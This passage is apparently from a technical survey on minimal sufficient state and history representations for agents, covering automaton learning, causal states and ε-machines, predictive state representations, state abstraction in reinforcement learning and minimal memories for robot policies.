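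### Splitting and merging from experience

An agent that can only act and sense has no table to start from. Weinstein and colleagues propose a procedure for this case. It begins with the sensor's own labels and changes them as evidence comes in:

1. Take an action at random and record the label before it, the action and the label after it.
2. If the same label and action have led to a different label before, split the earlier label. The procedure divides the world states that carry it at random into two groups of nearly equal size, and each group gets a new label.
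3. If two labels come from the same original sensation and the records show the same consistent outcomes for both, merge them. This requires at least N records, where N is a number that the user sets.

Splitting alone would eventually produce a sufficient partition, since in the worst case every state would get its own label. Merging removes unnecessary distinctions.

They tested the procedure on a simulated mouse in a cheese maze. The mouse chooses left or right at each junction and cannot go back. The maze branches three times, which gives 15 states: the entrance, two junctions after the first choice, four after the second, and eight end points. The initial labels distinguish only states with cheese from states without it. An action at an end point changes nothing. After a set number of steps, the mouse returns to the entrance but keeps its record of past steps.

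In the run the paper illustrates, the labels reached the minimal sufficient refinement after 435 steps. Over 20 runs from different initialisations, the mean was 364 steps. Weinstein and colleagues also varied the depth of the maze and the amount and placement of cheese, and report that the procedure consistently found the right partition.

For comparison, an observer with the transition table needs at most three rounds of splitting, because any three actions lead to an end point from anywhere in the maze. An agent that knew the maze's shape could visit all eight end points in 24 moves. The procedure doesn't have this information, and it also wastes much of its experience. When a label proves inconsistent, the procedure doesn't use its record to choose which states go into which half. A class of 12 states can be split evenly in 462 ways, and this number grows exponentially with the size of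 the class.

Weinstein and colleagues do not prove that the procedure reaches the minimal partition, and they describe finding a provably correct algorithm from the agent's perspective as an open problem. They expect that theirs might fail with many more actions. The procedure can also alternate between splitting and merging the same labels if the threshold N is too low, especially for states that the agent seldom reaches. A larger world needs a larger N, but they have no formula for it and adjust it by hand.

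Calling this the agent's perspective is also questionable, because the procedure splits a label by assigning new labels to the underlying world states, and the sensor then reports those labels. Weinstein and colleagues describe this as the agent developing new sensors. A designer can change a sensor this way in a simulation, but an agent in the smell corridor cannot make its nose respond differently in cells 0 and 1. It has to work out which of the two it is in from its past actions and sensations.

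### Learning with a guarantee

Older methods of automaton learning avoid this problem because they never label the world's states. They build the quotient directly from experiments, so the agent learns how the classes are connected without needing to see which world states belong to each. Dana Angluin published one of the best-known methods in 1987, and Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire developed the others in the following years.

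In the table, n is the number of classes the agent can reach, k is the number of actions, c is the length of the longest counterexample, and δ is the permitted probability of error. A counterexample is a sequence of actions for which the agent's current model predicts the wrong sensation.

| Method | What it assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin | A reset to a fixed starting state, and a teacher who supplies counterexamples | The exact quotient, after at most n − 1 wrong models and a number of experiments of order kcn² |
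| Rivest and Schapire, with a teacher | A teacher, but no reset | The exact quotient with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n, k, c and log(1/δ) |
| Rivest and Schapire, without a teacher | No reset, but every action is a one-to-one rearrangement of the states | A correct model with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the number of different tests and log(1/δ) |

Angluin's learner fills in a table by experiment. Each row stands for a sequence of actions from the starting state, each column stands for a sequence to try next, and the entry is the final sensation. If two rows differ, their sequences lead to states that must be in different classes. The learner adds rows and columns until every action from a known row leads to a known row and identical rows always have identical successors. It then treats each distinct row as a class and proposes the resulting machine.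 If the machine is wrong, the teacher's counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row. There are at most n distinct rows, so the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong machines.

Without a teacher, no method can learn every world from action and sensation in time polynomial in the number of classes. Suppose a lock opens after the right sequence of 20 presses on two buttons, a wrong press undoes all progress, and the agent can sense only whether the lock is open. The lock has 21 states but 1,048,576 possible sequences. Each press completes at most one new sequence of 20, so an agent without a teacher may need more than a million presses to open the lock even once.

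An agent without a teacher can still test its model on random sequences of actions. If the model is wrong on at least 1% of them, the chance that 459 independent tests reveal no error is below 1%. However, such tests provide little evidence about rare sequences, and a model in which the lock never opens would almost certainly pass.

The reset is easier to replace. In the corridor, four moves to the right take the left–right body to cell 2 wherever it starts. Some worlds have no sequence that always leads to the same place, but every quotient with n classes has a *homing sequence*, whose sensations reveal which class the agent has reached at the end. Any sequence of actions can be extended into one. While two starting classes give the same sensations but end in different classes, we append actions that distinguish the two end classes. Each addition separates starting classes that previously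 gave the same sensations, so at most n − 1 are needed.

An agent that does not know the quotient cannot do this construction in advance. Rivest and Schapire's learner therefore guesses a homing sequence and runs a separate copy of Angluin's method for each series of sensations the guess produces. If the same experiment later gives two different results after the same series, the guess was not a homing sequence, and the learner extends it.

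Rivest and Schapire's other approach classifies tests instead of states. Sakcak and colleagues describe it as building a model from equivalence classes of tests, where a test is one or more consecutive actions and observations. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result whenever they start from the same state. Rivest and Schapire call the number of these equivalence classes the world's *diversity*, which can be far smaller than the number of classes in the minimal sufficient partition.

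An agent sees one lamp at a time in a ring of ten, each on or off. It can rotate the ring one place in either direction or switch the lamp in view. All 1,024 arrangements are in different classes, because the agent can rotate any lamp into view. But the final sensation after any sequence of actions depends only on the original setting of one lamp and whether the agent switched that lamp an odd or even number of times. There are therefore only 20 different tests, two for each lamp. An agent that keeps track of their results can predict everything it will see without listing the 1,024 classes.

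## What the agent itself can hold: partitions of histories

An agent that knew which class the current world state belonged to could predict everything it would sense, but agents rarely start with that knowledge. An agent has only its history, so its memory has to sort histories instead of world states.

In this example, the left–right body is equally likely to start in any of the smell corridor's five cells. After its first sensation, the agent either knows its cell or is in one of four states of partial knowledge. The table shows how each of these four states changes.

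| Cells where the agent may be | After left | After right |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or 2 | smell: −2; no smell: 1 | smell: 2; no smell: −1 |
| −1, 0 or 1 | smell: −2; no smell: −1 or 0 | smell: 2; no smell: 0 or 1 |
| −1 or 0 | smell: −2; no smell: −1 | no smell: 0 or 1 |
| 0 or 1 | no smell: −1 or 0 | smell: 2; no smell: 1 |

The five known cells and the four rows of the table make nine classes of histories, although the corridor has only five classes of world states. Once the agent has found its cell, it never returns to the four classes in the table.

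The number of classes also depends on what the agent can assume about where it starts. If the starting probabilities are unequal, two histories that leave the same two cells possible may give those cells different odds, and the number can rise to 11.

### When two histories belong together

Write h and h′ for two histories, a₁ … aₖ for a sequence of future actions and o₁ … oₖ for the sensations that follow them. The two histories belong to the same class if

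P(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ) = P(o₁ … oₖ | h′, a₁ … aₖ)

for every length k, every sequence of actions and every sequence of sensations. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, use this definition for an agent's model of its environment. The actions appear as conditions because the agent is free to choose them, and the formula compares what would happen under every choice. Histories of different lengths can share a class. For example, "smell, right, smell" and "no smell, right, no smell, right, smell" both put the left–right body in cell 2.

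In statistics, a summary of the data is *sufficient* for a prediction if it gives the same probabilities as the full data. The class of a history is sufficient because all histories in a class give the same probabilities by definition. It is also *minimal*, meaning that every other sufficient summary draws at least the same distinctions. If another sufficient summary has the same value for h and h′, the two histories give the same predictions, so they belong to the same class.

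An agent that keeps only the class can still update it. Suppose the agent takes action a after history h and then senses o. By the definition of conditional probability, the new history gives these predictions:

P(o₁ … oₖ | h, a, o, a₁ … aₖ) = P(o, o₁ … oₖ | h, a, a₁ … aₖ) / P(o | h, a)

If h and h′ share a class, they have the same numerator and denominator, so the extended histories share a class too. The old class, the action and the new sensation therefore determine the new class, and the agent can discard the rest of its past. This assumes only that later actions cannot affect earlier sensations.

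This update requires the new sensation, unlike the update for world states. A class of histories may give only probabilities for the next sensation, so the agent has to observe which one occurs.

The uniqueness theorem for world states also applies to histories, because the set of all histories is itself a deterministic system. Its states are histories, its "actions" are pairs of an action and a sensation, and each pair takes a history to the same history with the pair added at the end. If each history is labeled with the probabilities it gives for the next sensation after each action, the partition just defined is the coarsest sufficient partition that separates different labels. Some sensations cannot occur after some histories, and the missing transitions can destroy uniqueness. Putting all the impossible histories into one extra class fills these gaps.

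Automata theorists have used a yes-or-no version of the same equivalence since the 1950s. They call a set of strings of symbols a *language*. Two strings are equivalent if appending the same string to both always gives results that are either both in the language or both outside it. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest deterministic automaton for the language has one state per class. The language of strings with an even number of 1s has two classes, while the language of strings with equally many 0s and 1s has infinitely many, because a string with m extra 0s can be completed only by a string with m extra 1s, so each m gives a different class.

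The equivalence of histories replaces strings with histories and membership with probabilities. If a nondeterministic automaton with n states recognises a language, the language has at most 2ⁿ classes. No such bound exists for probabilities, since a noisy world with two hidden states can have infinitely many classes of histories.

### Memory as a transition system

Sakcak and colleagues describe a robot's memory as an *information transition system*, a set of memory states with a rule for moving between them when a new action and sensation arrive. They use "information" in John von Neumann's sense, meaning what a player knows in a game with hidden moves, and not in the sense Claude Shannon defined later, a quantity measured in bits.

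The largest such system stores the whole history. It needs no design, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A designer can make the memory smaller by merging histories. As with world states, Sakcak and colleagues require the partition to be sufficient, so that the robot can update its memory without the discarded history. The designer also chooses which histories the memory must keep apart. These may be histories that lead to different predictions, as above, or to different answers to a question about the robot.

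One of their examples is a robot in a ring that red and green gates divide into regions. Every region has one gate of each colour. An observer sees the colour of each gate the robot crosses and wants to know whether the robot has always gone round in the same direction. Crossing gates in one direction gives alternating colours, and turning back through a gate gives the same colour twice. Four memory states are enough:

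- the robot has crossed no gate;
- the colours have alternated so far, and the last was red;
- the colours have alternated so far, and the last was green;
- some colour has occurred twice in a row.

The first three give the same answer to the observer's question, but the next colour affects them differently. A red gate reveals a reversal if it follows a red gate, but not if it follows a green one or is the first gate.

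*On nondeterminism in combinatorial filters* (2021) uses a ring with two moving bodies. Three beams, a, b and c, divide the ring into three sectors. When a body crosses a beam, the observer learns which beam was crossed, but not which body crossed it or in which direction. The observer knows where the bodies start and must track whether they are in the same sector.

Here too, four memory states are enough. Any two different sectors of the ring meet at exactly one beam, so when the bodies are apart, the observer needs to remember only the beam between their sectors. A crossing at that beam means one body has joined the other, and a crossing at either of the other beams means one body has moved into the third sector.

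| Memory state | Crossing at a | Crossing at b | Crossing at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | apart at a | apart at b | apart at c |
| Apart at a | together | apart at c | apart at b |
| Apart at b | apart at c | together | apart at a |
| Apart at c | apart at b | apart at a | together |

No smaller memory works. "Together" needs its own state because it gives a different answer. The other three also need separate states, because a crossing at a brings the bodies together if they were apart at a, but not if they were apart at b or c.

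The observer can answer the question without knowing where the bodies are. If the bodies are apart at a and beam a is crossed, they are now together, but they could be in either of the two sectors beside that beam. The four states are therefore too few to predict the beam crossings. Two bodies together in one sector can't cross the beam on the far side of the ring, and the memory state "together" does not determine which beam that is.

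### Causal states and the even process

In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced into physics the idea of grouping histories into classes when they give the same predictions. They studied processes that an observer watches without acting. In this field, later named computational mechanics, the classes are called *causal states*, and the causal states with their transitions form an *ε-machine*. In 2001, Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no other set of states predicts better, and that any set that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory.

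The version for agents that act is the *ε-transducer*. For each causal state and action, it gives the probability of each sensation together with the causal state that follows. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, credit Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) with proving that it is minimal. Baltieri and colleagues also define causal states for an agent with a fixed policy. There can be far fewer of these because the agent never takes some courses of action.

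A standard example from computational mechanics is the *even process*, which produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. Between any two 0s, the number of 1s is always even. The process has two hidden states:

- in state A, it produces a 0 with probability 1/2 and stays in A, or produces a 1 with probability 1/2 and moves to B;
- in state B, it always produces a 1 and returns to A.

A 0 reveals that the process is in A. From then on, the observer needs to remember only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. These two cases are the two causal states. After an even number of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after an odd number it must be a 1.

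Half of the visits to A lead to B, and every visit to B leads back to A. The process is therefore in A twice as often as in B, and the long-run weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The memory needed to record the causal state is the entropy of these weights:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

This is less than one bit because the two states are not equally likely, so an efficient code for a long list of them can use fewer than one binary digit per entry.

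The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for an observer who knows the causal state. The uncertainty is one bit in A and zero in B, which gives (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol. An observer without memory knows only that 1s make up two thirds of the sequence, so its uncertainty is 0.918 bits per symbol. (The memory is also 0.918 bits because the proportions of 1s and 0s happen to match the weights of A and B.) Keeping track of the causal state therefore reduces uncertainty by about a quarter of a bit per symbol.

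No fixed window of past symbols can replace the causal state. If the last 20 symbols are all 1s, an observer who sees only those symbols can't tell whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. This happens with probability 1/1,024, since the process must produce a 1 at each of ten steps where a 0 was equally likely. The observer's best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is 0 is then 1/3, although the true probability is either 1/2 or zero. Doubling the window makes this much rarer, but no window rules it out. An observer who updates the causal state with each symbol always knows whether the number is even or odd after the first 0.

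Before the first 0, the observer doesn't know which state the process is in. If the process has been running for a long time when the observer arrives, this uncertainty adds two classes: an even number of 1s so far, where state A has probability 2/3, and an odd number, where it has probability 1/2. The usual count of two causal states leaves these out because it assumes an infinite past, which contains a 0 with probability one.

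### Beliefs about hidden states and predictions of tests

Engineers often give an agent a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, given the history. If b(x) is the present probability of hidden state x, the agent takes action a and then senses o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(x′) = Σₓ b(x) P(x′, o | x, a) / P(o | b, a)

The belief state is a sufficient summary because the agent can compute its next belief and all its predictions from it. Sakcak and colleagues therefore treat this procedure, the *Bayesian filter*, as an information transition system whose memory states are distributions. The Kalman filter is the special case in which the world is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. The distribution is then always Gaussian too, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely, even if the hidden state varies continuously.

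A belief state need not be minimal. If the corridor's floor can be blue or green, an agent that can smell but not see can hold different beliefs about the colour and still make the same predictions, so these beliefs correspond to the same causal state.

Like Rivest and Schapire's method, *predictive state representations* use *tests*. A test succeeds if the agent takes a given sequence of actions and a particular sequence of sensations follows. The agent keeps a list of success probabilities for a few *core tests*, from which it can compute the success probability of any other test. This list replaces a belief about where the agent is, so the representation needs no hidden states.

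Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced these representations in the early 2000s. They proved that a world with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests. The argument is short. For each test t, write down the n probabilities that t succeeds, one for each hidden state. The success probability after a history h is then a weighted sum of these numbers, with the beliefs as weights:

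P(t | h) = Σₓ b(x) P(t | x)

Each test thus has a list of n numbers, and at most n such lists can be linearly independent. We can therefore choose at most n core tests whose lists are linearly independent and write every other test's list as a linear combination of theirs. After any history, that test's success probability is the same linear combination of the core tests' success probabilities.

For the even process, the single symbols 0 and 1 can serve as core tests. Their success probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2 in state A, and 0 and 1 in state B. The probability of a 1 followed by a 0 is then

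P(10) = ½ P(1) − ½ P(0),

which gives 0 in A and 1/2 in B, as it should. The formula also holds when the observer does not know the state.

To update its list of core-test probabilities after action a and sensation o, the agent divides the probability of "a, o, then the core test" by the probability of "a, o" for each core test. The same ratio updates a causal state. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for all the core tests, so these probabilities work as coordinates for the causal states but do not reduce their number.

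Sakcak and colleagues proved that, in the deterministic case, the results of all of Rivest and Schapire's tests (20 for the ring of lamps) identify a world state's class in the minimal sufficient partition.

The main difference between belief states and core tests is that belief states refer to hidden states. To compute a belief, the agent needs a model of those states, and two models with different hidden states can give the same probabilities for every sensation. The agent's beliefs would then depend on which model it used, although no experiment could distinguish the two. The probability of a test refers only to actions and sensations, so the agent can check it by carrying out the test often enough. An advantage of belief states is that a designer who trusts the model can read them directly, for instance as a 90% chance that the robot is in the kitchen. Researchers have also looked for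 belief states inside trained transformers.

### A two-state world with infinitely many causal states

Baltieri and colleagues give an example of a world with one hidden bit and two actions. "Reset" sets the bit by a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability between zero and one half.

Suppose the readings are wrong 10% of the time. Each reading of 1 multiplies by nine the odds that the bit is 1, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. Let d be the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset, including the reading that came with the reset. The odds are 9ᵈ to 1, so each value of d gives a different prediction for the next reading if the agent holds.

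| d | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.9878 | 0.8902 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.8989 |

The predictions approach 0.9 but never reach it, so no two values of d give the same prediction. The agent can hold for any number of steps, so d can be any whole number, and the world has infinitely many causal states although it has only two hidden states. By the theorem on core tests, two tests are enough to describe all the causal states, for example a reading of 1 after holding and a reading of 0 after holding.

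There can be infinitely many belief states because of the noise. In a deterministic world with n states, a history either rules out a starting state or determines which of the n states it has led to. Each starting state therefore has at most n + 1 possible outcomes, so there are at most (n + 1)ⁿ different belief states. For the five cells of the corridor, this limit is 7,776, but the actual number is nine. A noisy reading usually doesn't rule out any states. It only changes their probabilities, and these changes can accumulate indefinitely.

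### Why generating takes less memory than predicting

A simulator of the world with the hidden bit needs only two states. It stores the bit, flips a coin at each reset and adds a random error to each reading, and so produces sensations with exactly the right probabilities under every course of action. An agent that has to predict those sensations, however, needs infinitely many states.

The simulator needs less memory because it can store the result of its own coin flip, whereas the agent cannot see the flip and has to infer it from the readings. More generally, a predictor's state must be a function of the history, while a generator's state can contain information that no history reveals. Every ε-transducer can also serve as a generator, by drawing each sensation at random from the probabilities it gives. The smallest generator therefore never has more states than the smallest predictor,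 and it may have far fewer.

The number of core tests is a lower limit on the number of states in any such simulator. A simulator with m states is itself a world with m hidden states, so predicting the sensations it produces takes at most m core tests. Each simulator in the table has as many states as there are core tests, so none of them can be smaller.

| World | States in the simulator | Core tests | Causal states |
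|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even process | 2 | 2 | 2, plus 2 before the first 0 |
| Left–right body, equally likely starts | 5 | 5 | 5, plus 4 before it finds its cell |
| Hidden bit with reset and hold | 2 | 2 | infinitely many |

Rosas and colleagues study this difference because developers may want to test an AI agent in a simulated environment before release, and an accurate simulation can be expensive. The agent is like the philosophers' brain in a vat, which receives signals from a computer and cannot compare them with a world outside. No agent, however clever, can tell apart two simulators that give the same probabilities of sensations for every sequence of actions, so the developers can choose whichever suits their purpose. The full history always works as the simulator's memory, but it is the most wasteful choice. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the character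 in a Jorge Luis Borges story who cannot forget anything.

Rosas and colleagues find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. A small generator is best for running many tests with little computation. To find out what an agent could learn about its environment, developers need a model whose states depend only on what the agent has done and sensed. Rosas and colleagues show that every such model that an agent could compute as it goes along reduces to the ε-transducer by a bisimulation.

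They also allow models with *quasi-probabilities*, which can be negative as long as the resulting probabilities of sensations are valid. The formula for the even process already contained a negative weight, −½ P(0). Such models can be smaller than any ordinary simulator, but they are harder to interpret, because a weight of −0.2 on a hidden state cannot be the chance that the world is in that state.

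### What happens to noise

Suppose the corridor agent also sees a lamp that shows red or green at each step, chosen by a fair coin flip independent of everything else. Its sensation is now a pair, such as "smell, red". For any history, the probability of a sequence of k pairs is the probability of the smells multiplied by (1/2)ᵏ. Two histories that gave the same predictions without the lamp still do, whatever colours the agent has seen, so the lamp adds no causal states.

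If the lamp is all the agent can see, one causal state is enough. Rosas and colleagues call such an interface between agent and world *memoryless*. Their exact condition is that the probability of a sequence of sensations is a product with one factor for each step, where each factor may depend only on the action at that step.

For partitions of world states, by contrast, no partition that separates the lamp's two colours is sufficient if the next colour is random, as with the button that lights a red or a green lamp. Including the results of all future coin flips in the world state makes the world deterministic, but two states with different future flips will then produce different colours at some point. The minimal sufficient partition must therefore separate them, so it has infinitely many classes, and an agent could never find out which one it was in. Sakcak and colleagues instead treat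 random disturbances as an extra input to the world that the robot's memory does not receive.

How a partition of histories treats noise also depends on what it has to preserve. The rule for world states separates any two with different sensations, and the same rule for histories would separate any two whose latest sensations differ. An agent following this rule would need two classes for the lamp, "just saw red" and "just saw green", although both give the same predictions. For a screen of 100 pixels that each turn black or white at random, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ classes instead of one.

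The rule makes a difference even when the sensations are not pure noise. In the even process, the histories 0 and 011 belong to the same causal state because the number of 1s since the last 0 is even in both. Their latest symbols differ, so the rule would separate them and raise the number of classes from two to three. Causal states preserve information about the past, including the present sensation, only insofar as it helps to predict future sensations.

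Randomness alone does not make a sensation irrelevant in this sense. If the lamp repeats its last colour 90% of the time, its present colour helps to predict the next one. The agent then has to remember this colour, which doubles the number of causal states, even if the lamp affects nothing else in the corridor.

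## When only some sensations, tasks or behaviours matter

The partitions so far had to support predictions of every sensation after every course of action. Many agents need fewer predictions. A cleaning robot may not need to predict the colour of the carpet, and a robot that always follows the same route doesn't need to predict what it would sense elsewhere. Requiring fewer predictions can make the partition coarser, though often by less than one might expect.

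### Predicting some sensations and ignoring others

Suppose the smell corridor has a lamp that is visible only from cell 0, and the left–right agent wants to predict only smells. Looking for the lamp can improve its predictions, even though the lamp never affects a smell. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the five cells and smells nothing, it is in cell −1, 0 or 1, and a move to the right brings a smell with probability 1/3. If it also sees the lamp, it is in cell 0, and a move to the right can't bring a smell. If it doesn't see the lamp, the probability is 1/2.

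The agent therefore needs the lamp as evidence, even though it is not trying to predict when it will see the lamp. The lamp that shows red or green at random carries no information about smells, so the agent does not need it as evidence.

Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2007), in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, turned this into a problem about partitions of sensations. They first group the sensations that the agent does not care to distinguish, such as "no smell, lamp" and "no smell, no lamp". They then look for a refinement of these groups that loses no accuracy. Let h be the agent's full history, and let H be what remains of it if the agent records only the refined group of each sensation. The refinement is *accurate* if

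p(T | H) = p(T | h)

for every possible history h and every test T about the original groups. In the corridor, the original groups fail because p(T | H) is 1/3 while p(T | h) is either 0 or 1/2. An accurate refinement is *minimal* if no coarser one is also accurate.

The paper's main example is a three-by-three grid of squares, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. The agent starts on a random square, moves north, east, south or west, and sees the number of the square it reaches. It wants to predict only whether it will be in the right-hand column. The two original groups, the right-hand column and the other squares, are too coarse, because a step east leads to the right-hand column from square 2 but not from square 1. The table compares some partitions by the number of core tests each needs to predict everything about its groups.

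| Groups of squares | Accurate about the right-hand column? | Core tests |
|---|---|---|
| The three columns | yes | 3 |
| The three columns, with square 1 on its own | yes | 9 |
| Nine single squares | yes | 9 |

Separating one more square makes the model as large as the full one. The agent must then also predict when it will see square 1, which requires keeping track of its row as well as its column. On a k by k grid, separating that square raises the number of core tests from k to k².

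To find a minimal refinement, Talvitie and colleagues look for pairs of sensations that must be in separate groups. Two sensations must be separated if replacing one with the other at a single moment in some history changes the probability of a test about the original groups. Comparing histories that differ at one moment is enough when the replacements are possible. If two histories that differ at several moments give different predictions, we can turn one into the other by replacing one sensation at a time, and at least one of these replacements must change the prediction.

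For a world with n core tests, they proved that the search needs to consider only tests of at most n steps and histories of fewer than n² steps. The search is therefore finite, but it is usually impractical because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The bound on histories can't be much lower in general, since Talvitie and colleagues constructed worlds in which the shortest revealing history has (n² − 1)/2 + 1 steps.

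The minimal refinement is unique if, for every pair of sensations, some history and action can be followed by either one. Otherwise there may be several, as there may be when transitions between world states are missing. If two sensations can never both follow the same history and action, there is no reason to separate them, so a third sensation may be able to join either of two groups that must stay apart.

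An accurate refinement does not have to predict its own groups. In one example, the agent wants to predict only when f or g will appear. State c follows state a with probability 0.2 and state b with probability 0.6, so a group containing a and b does not determine the chance of seeing c. However, the chance of seeing f two steps later, summed over all routes, is 0.3 from both a and b. The agent can therefore merge a with b while keeping c, d and e separate. The resulting model has four core tests, whereas any refinement that also predicts its own groups needs five.

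A faster method gives up this saving. It splits a group as soon as it finds a difference, then treats the new groups as targets too, much as partition refinement does for world states. On a five-by-five grid, it can discover the columns one at a time from right to left, using one-step tests. When Talvitie and colleagues let an agent explore this grid at random and estimate the probabilities from experience, this method found an accurate refinement with one-step tests, while the exhaustive search could not. However, a chance fluctuation in the data can cause a false split, which leads to further false splits.

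The saving can be large. They also tested a machine with five components, each in excellent, fair, poor or broken condition. An inspection reveals all the conditions, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible results, but the agent wants to predict only whether the machine will make good products. A machine with a broken component makes only bad ones. If nothing is broken, the agent needs to know only how many components are in each of the other three conditions, and there are 21 ways to divide five components among three conditions. With one more group for machines that have a broken component, the model needs 22 core tests instead of 1,024. (This single group is accurate only if a repair can't fix a broken component, since otherwise the number of broken components would affect the chance of a good product after a repair.)

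### Classes for earning reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the *reward* at each step and tries to maximise the total. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. The *value* of an action in a state is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought several ways of merging states into one framework. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world in which the state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward.) Two states can share a class if they have

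- the same dynamics and reward, meaning that each action gives the same expected reward and the same probability of reaching each class;
- the same values, meaning that each action is worth the same in both;
- the same best action.

In a deterministic world, the first condition is sufficiency with rewards in place of sensations. When it holds, every course of action earns the same reward from both states, so the second condition holds too. The second implies the third, but neither converse holds. Suppose the agent faces one of three boxes and can press a button or do nothing. Doing nothing earns no reward. The game ends after the box gives a reward, and each step of delay halves a reward's value.

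| Box | What pressing pays | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points at once | 4 |
| B | 8 points one step later | 4 |
| C | 6 points at once | 6 |

An agent that has to predict the payments needs three classes. If it only needs the values, boxes A and B can share a class. If it only needs to act well, one class is enough, because pressing is always best. But someone must already know the best action in each box to know that the boxes can share a class. The coarsest partition therefore stores a solution but gives little help in finding one.

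Even the condition on values rarely allows much merging if it has to hold exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions merge nothing in a world where no two situations are exactly alike.

*Value equivalence* applies a similar idea to models instead of partitions. Let v be a function that assigns a number to each state, and let π be a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The *Bellman update* of v at state x is

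(T_π v)(x) = E[r + γ v(x′)],

where r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and the average is over what can happen when the agent follows π. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for all of them. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on getting these updates right.

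A value-equivalent model can be false as well as coarse. Suppose a robot goes left or right with equal probability, and v is 0 on the left, 10 on the right and 5 in the middle. A model in which the robot always goes to the middle gives the correct average of 5, although the robot never goes there. If the set of functions also includes one that is 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, the model's update differs from the true one, so the model is no longer value equivalent. Each policy or function added to the sets can rule out more models. If the sets include every policy and every function, the only models left have the true transition probabilities and expected rewards.

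### Memory that supports a policy

With the boxes, we assumed that the agent can see which one it faces. An agent with limited sensors has to decide from its history, so we need to ask how much of it the agent must remember to act well. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy that may use the full history. A memory *supports* this policy if some rule that uses only the memory state always chooses the same action as the policy. The policy fixes every action, so the memory needs to process only the sensor readings.

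They proved that a memory supports the policy exactly when it comes from a sufficient partition of reading sequences that separates any two sequences that require different actions. A fixed policy therefore has exactly one minimal memory, by the earlier uniqueness theorem.

One of their examples has four cells. Cells 1 and 2 are side by side, cell 3 is above cell 2, and cell 4 is to the right of cell 3. The robot can stop, move up or move right, and its sensor reports only whether it is in cell 4, which is its goal. The policy in the table works from any starting cell, since a blocked move leaves the robot where it is.

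| Readings so far | Cells where the robot may be | Action |
|---|---|---|
| no | 1, 2 or 3 | right |
| no, no | 2 | up |
| no, no, no | 3 | right |
| any possible sequence ending in yes | 4 | stop |

The minimal memory keeps all four rows separate. It also has a starting state, before the first reading, and a state for impossible sequences. Its states match the sets of cells where the robot may be. Sakcak and colleagues relate this match to the Good Regulator Theorem, the 1970 result that, roughly, a system able to steer the world to a target must contain a model of the world.

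The match depends on how Sakcak and colleagues treat impossible readings. After the third row, the robot moves right into cell 4, so another "no" cannot occur. They require the memory to recognise such a sequence as impossible, and this requirement is the only reason to separate the first and third rows. Without it, three memory states are enough. The robot alternates between "right" and "up" until the sensor reads "yes", then stops. It reaches the goal from every starting cell, but its memory no longer shows which cells are possible.

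Their main application is a robot that finds shortest paths in a room with straight walls and no pillars. Its *gap sensor* reports, in order around the robot, the places where the distance to the visible wall jumps because a corner hides part of the room. The sensor doesn't measure distances or angles. Each action takes the robot in a straight line to a corner of the room. The current reading is not enough to choose the best action, because the robot can get the same reading at two points that it needs to leave in different directions.

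A memory called a *gap navigation tree* solves this problem. The root of the tree represents the robot's present position, and the tree changes when gaps appear or disappear. Sakcak and colleagues argue that, once built, the tree supports the shortest path to every corner and is the minimal memory that does so with this sensor. They only sketch the proof, and the claim of minimality rests on their statement in the sketch that the tree makes the same distinctions as the shortest-path policies taken together. The robot can find its way without coordinates or a map drawn to scale. The choice of actions also matters. Sakcak and colleagues note that if each action lasted a fixed time instead of ending at a corner, a sensor that determined the robot's action without any memory would also have to distinguish points by their distance from the corner.

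### Why a goal may have several minimal partitions

The uniqueness result is for one fixed policy. A goal can often be reached by several policies, and each has its own minimal memory. Suppose the left–right body has to reach either end of the smell corridor as quickly as possible, and a sensor tells it which class it is in. From cell −1 it must go left and from cell 1 it must go right, but from cell 0 both directions are equally good. There are two partitions that can't be made coarser:

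- {−2, −1, 0} and {1, 2}
- {−2, −1} and {0, 1, 2}

Joining them puts all five cells in one class. The agent would have to choose the same direction everywhere, and either direction is too slow from one of cells −1 and 1. Joining works for prediction because each world state has fixed consequences that every sufficient refinement must preserve. A goal leaves some choices open, and two partitions may depend on different choices. If speed doesn't matter, one class is enough because the agent can always go right, whereas predicting the smell takes five classes.

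### Learning which factors a task requires

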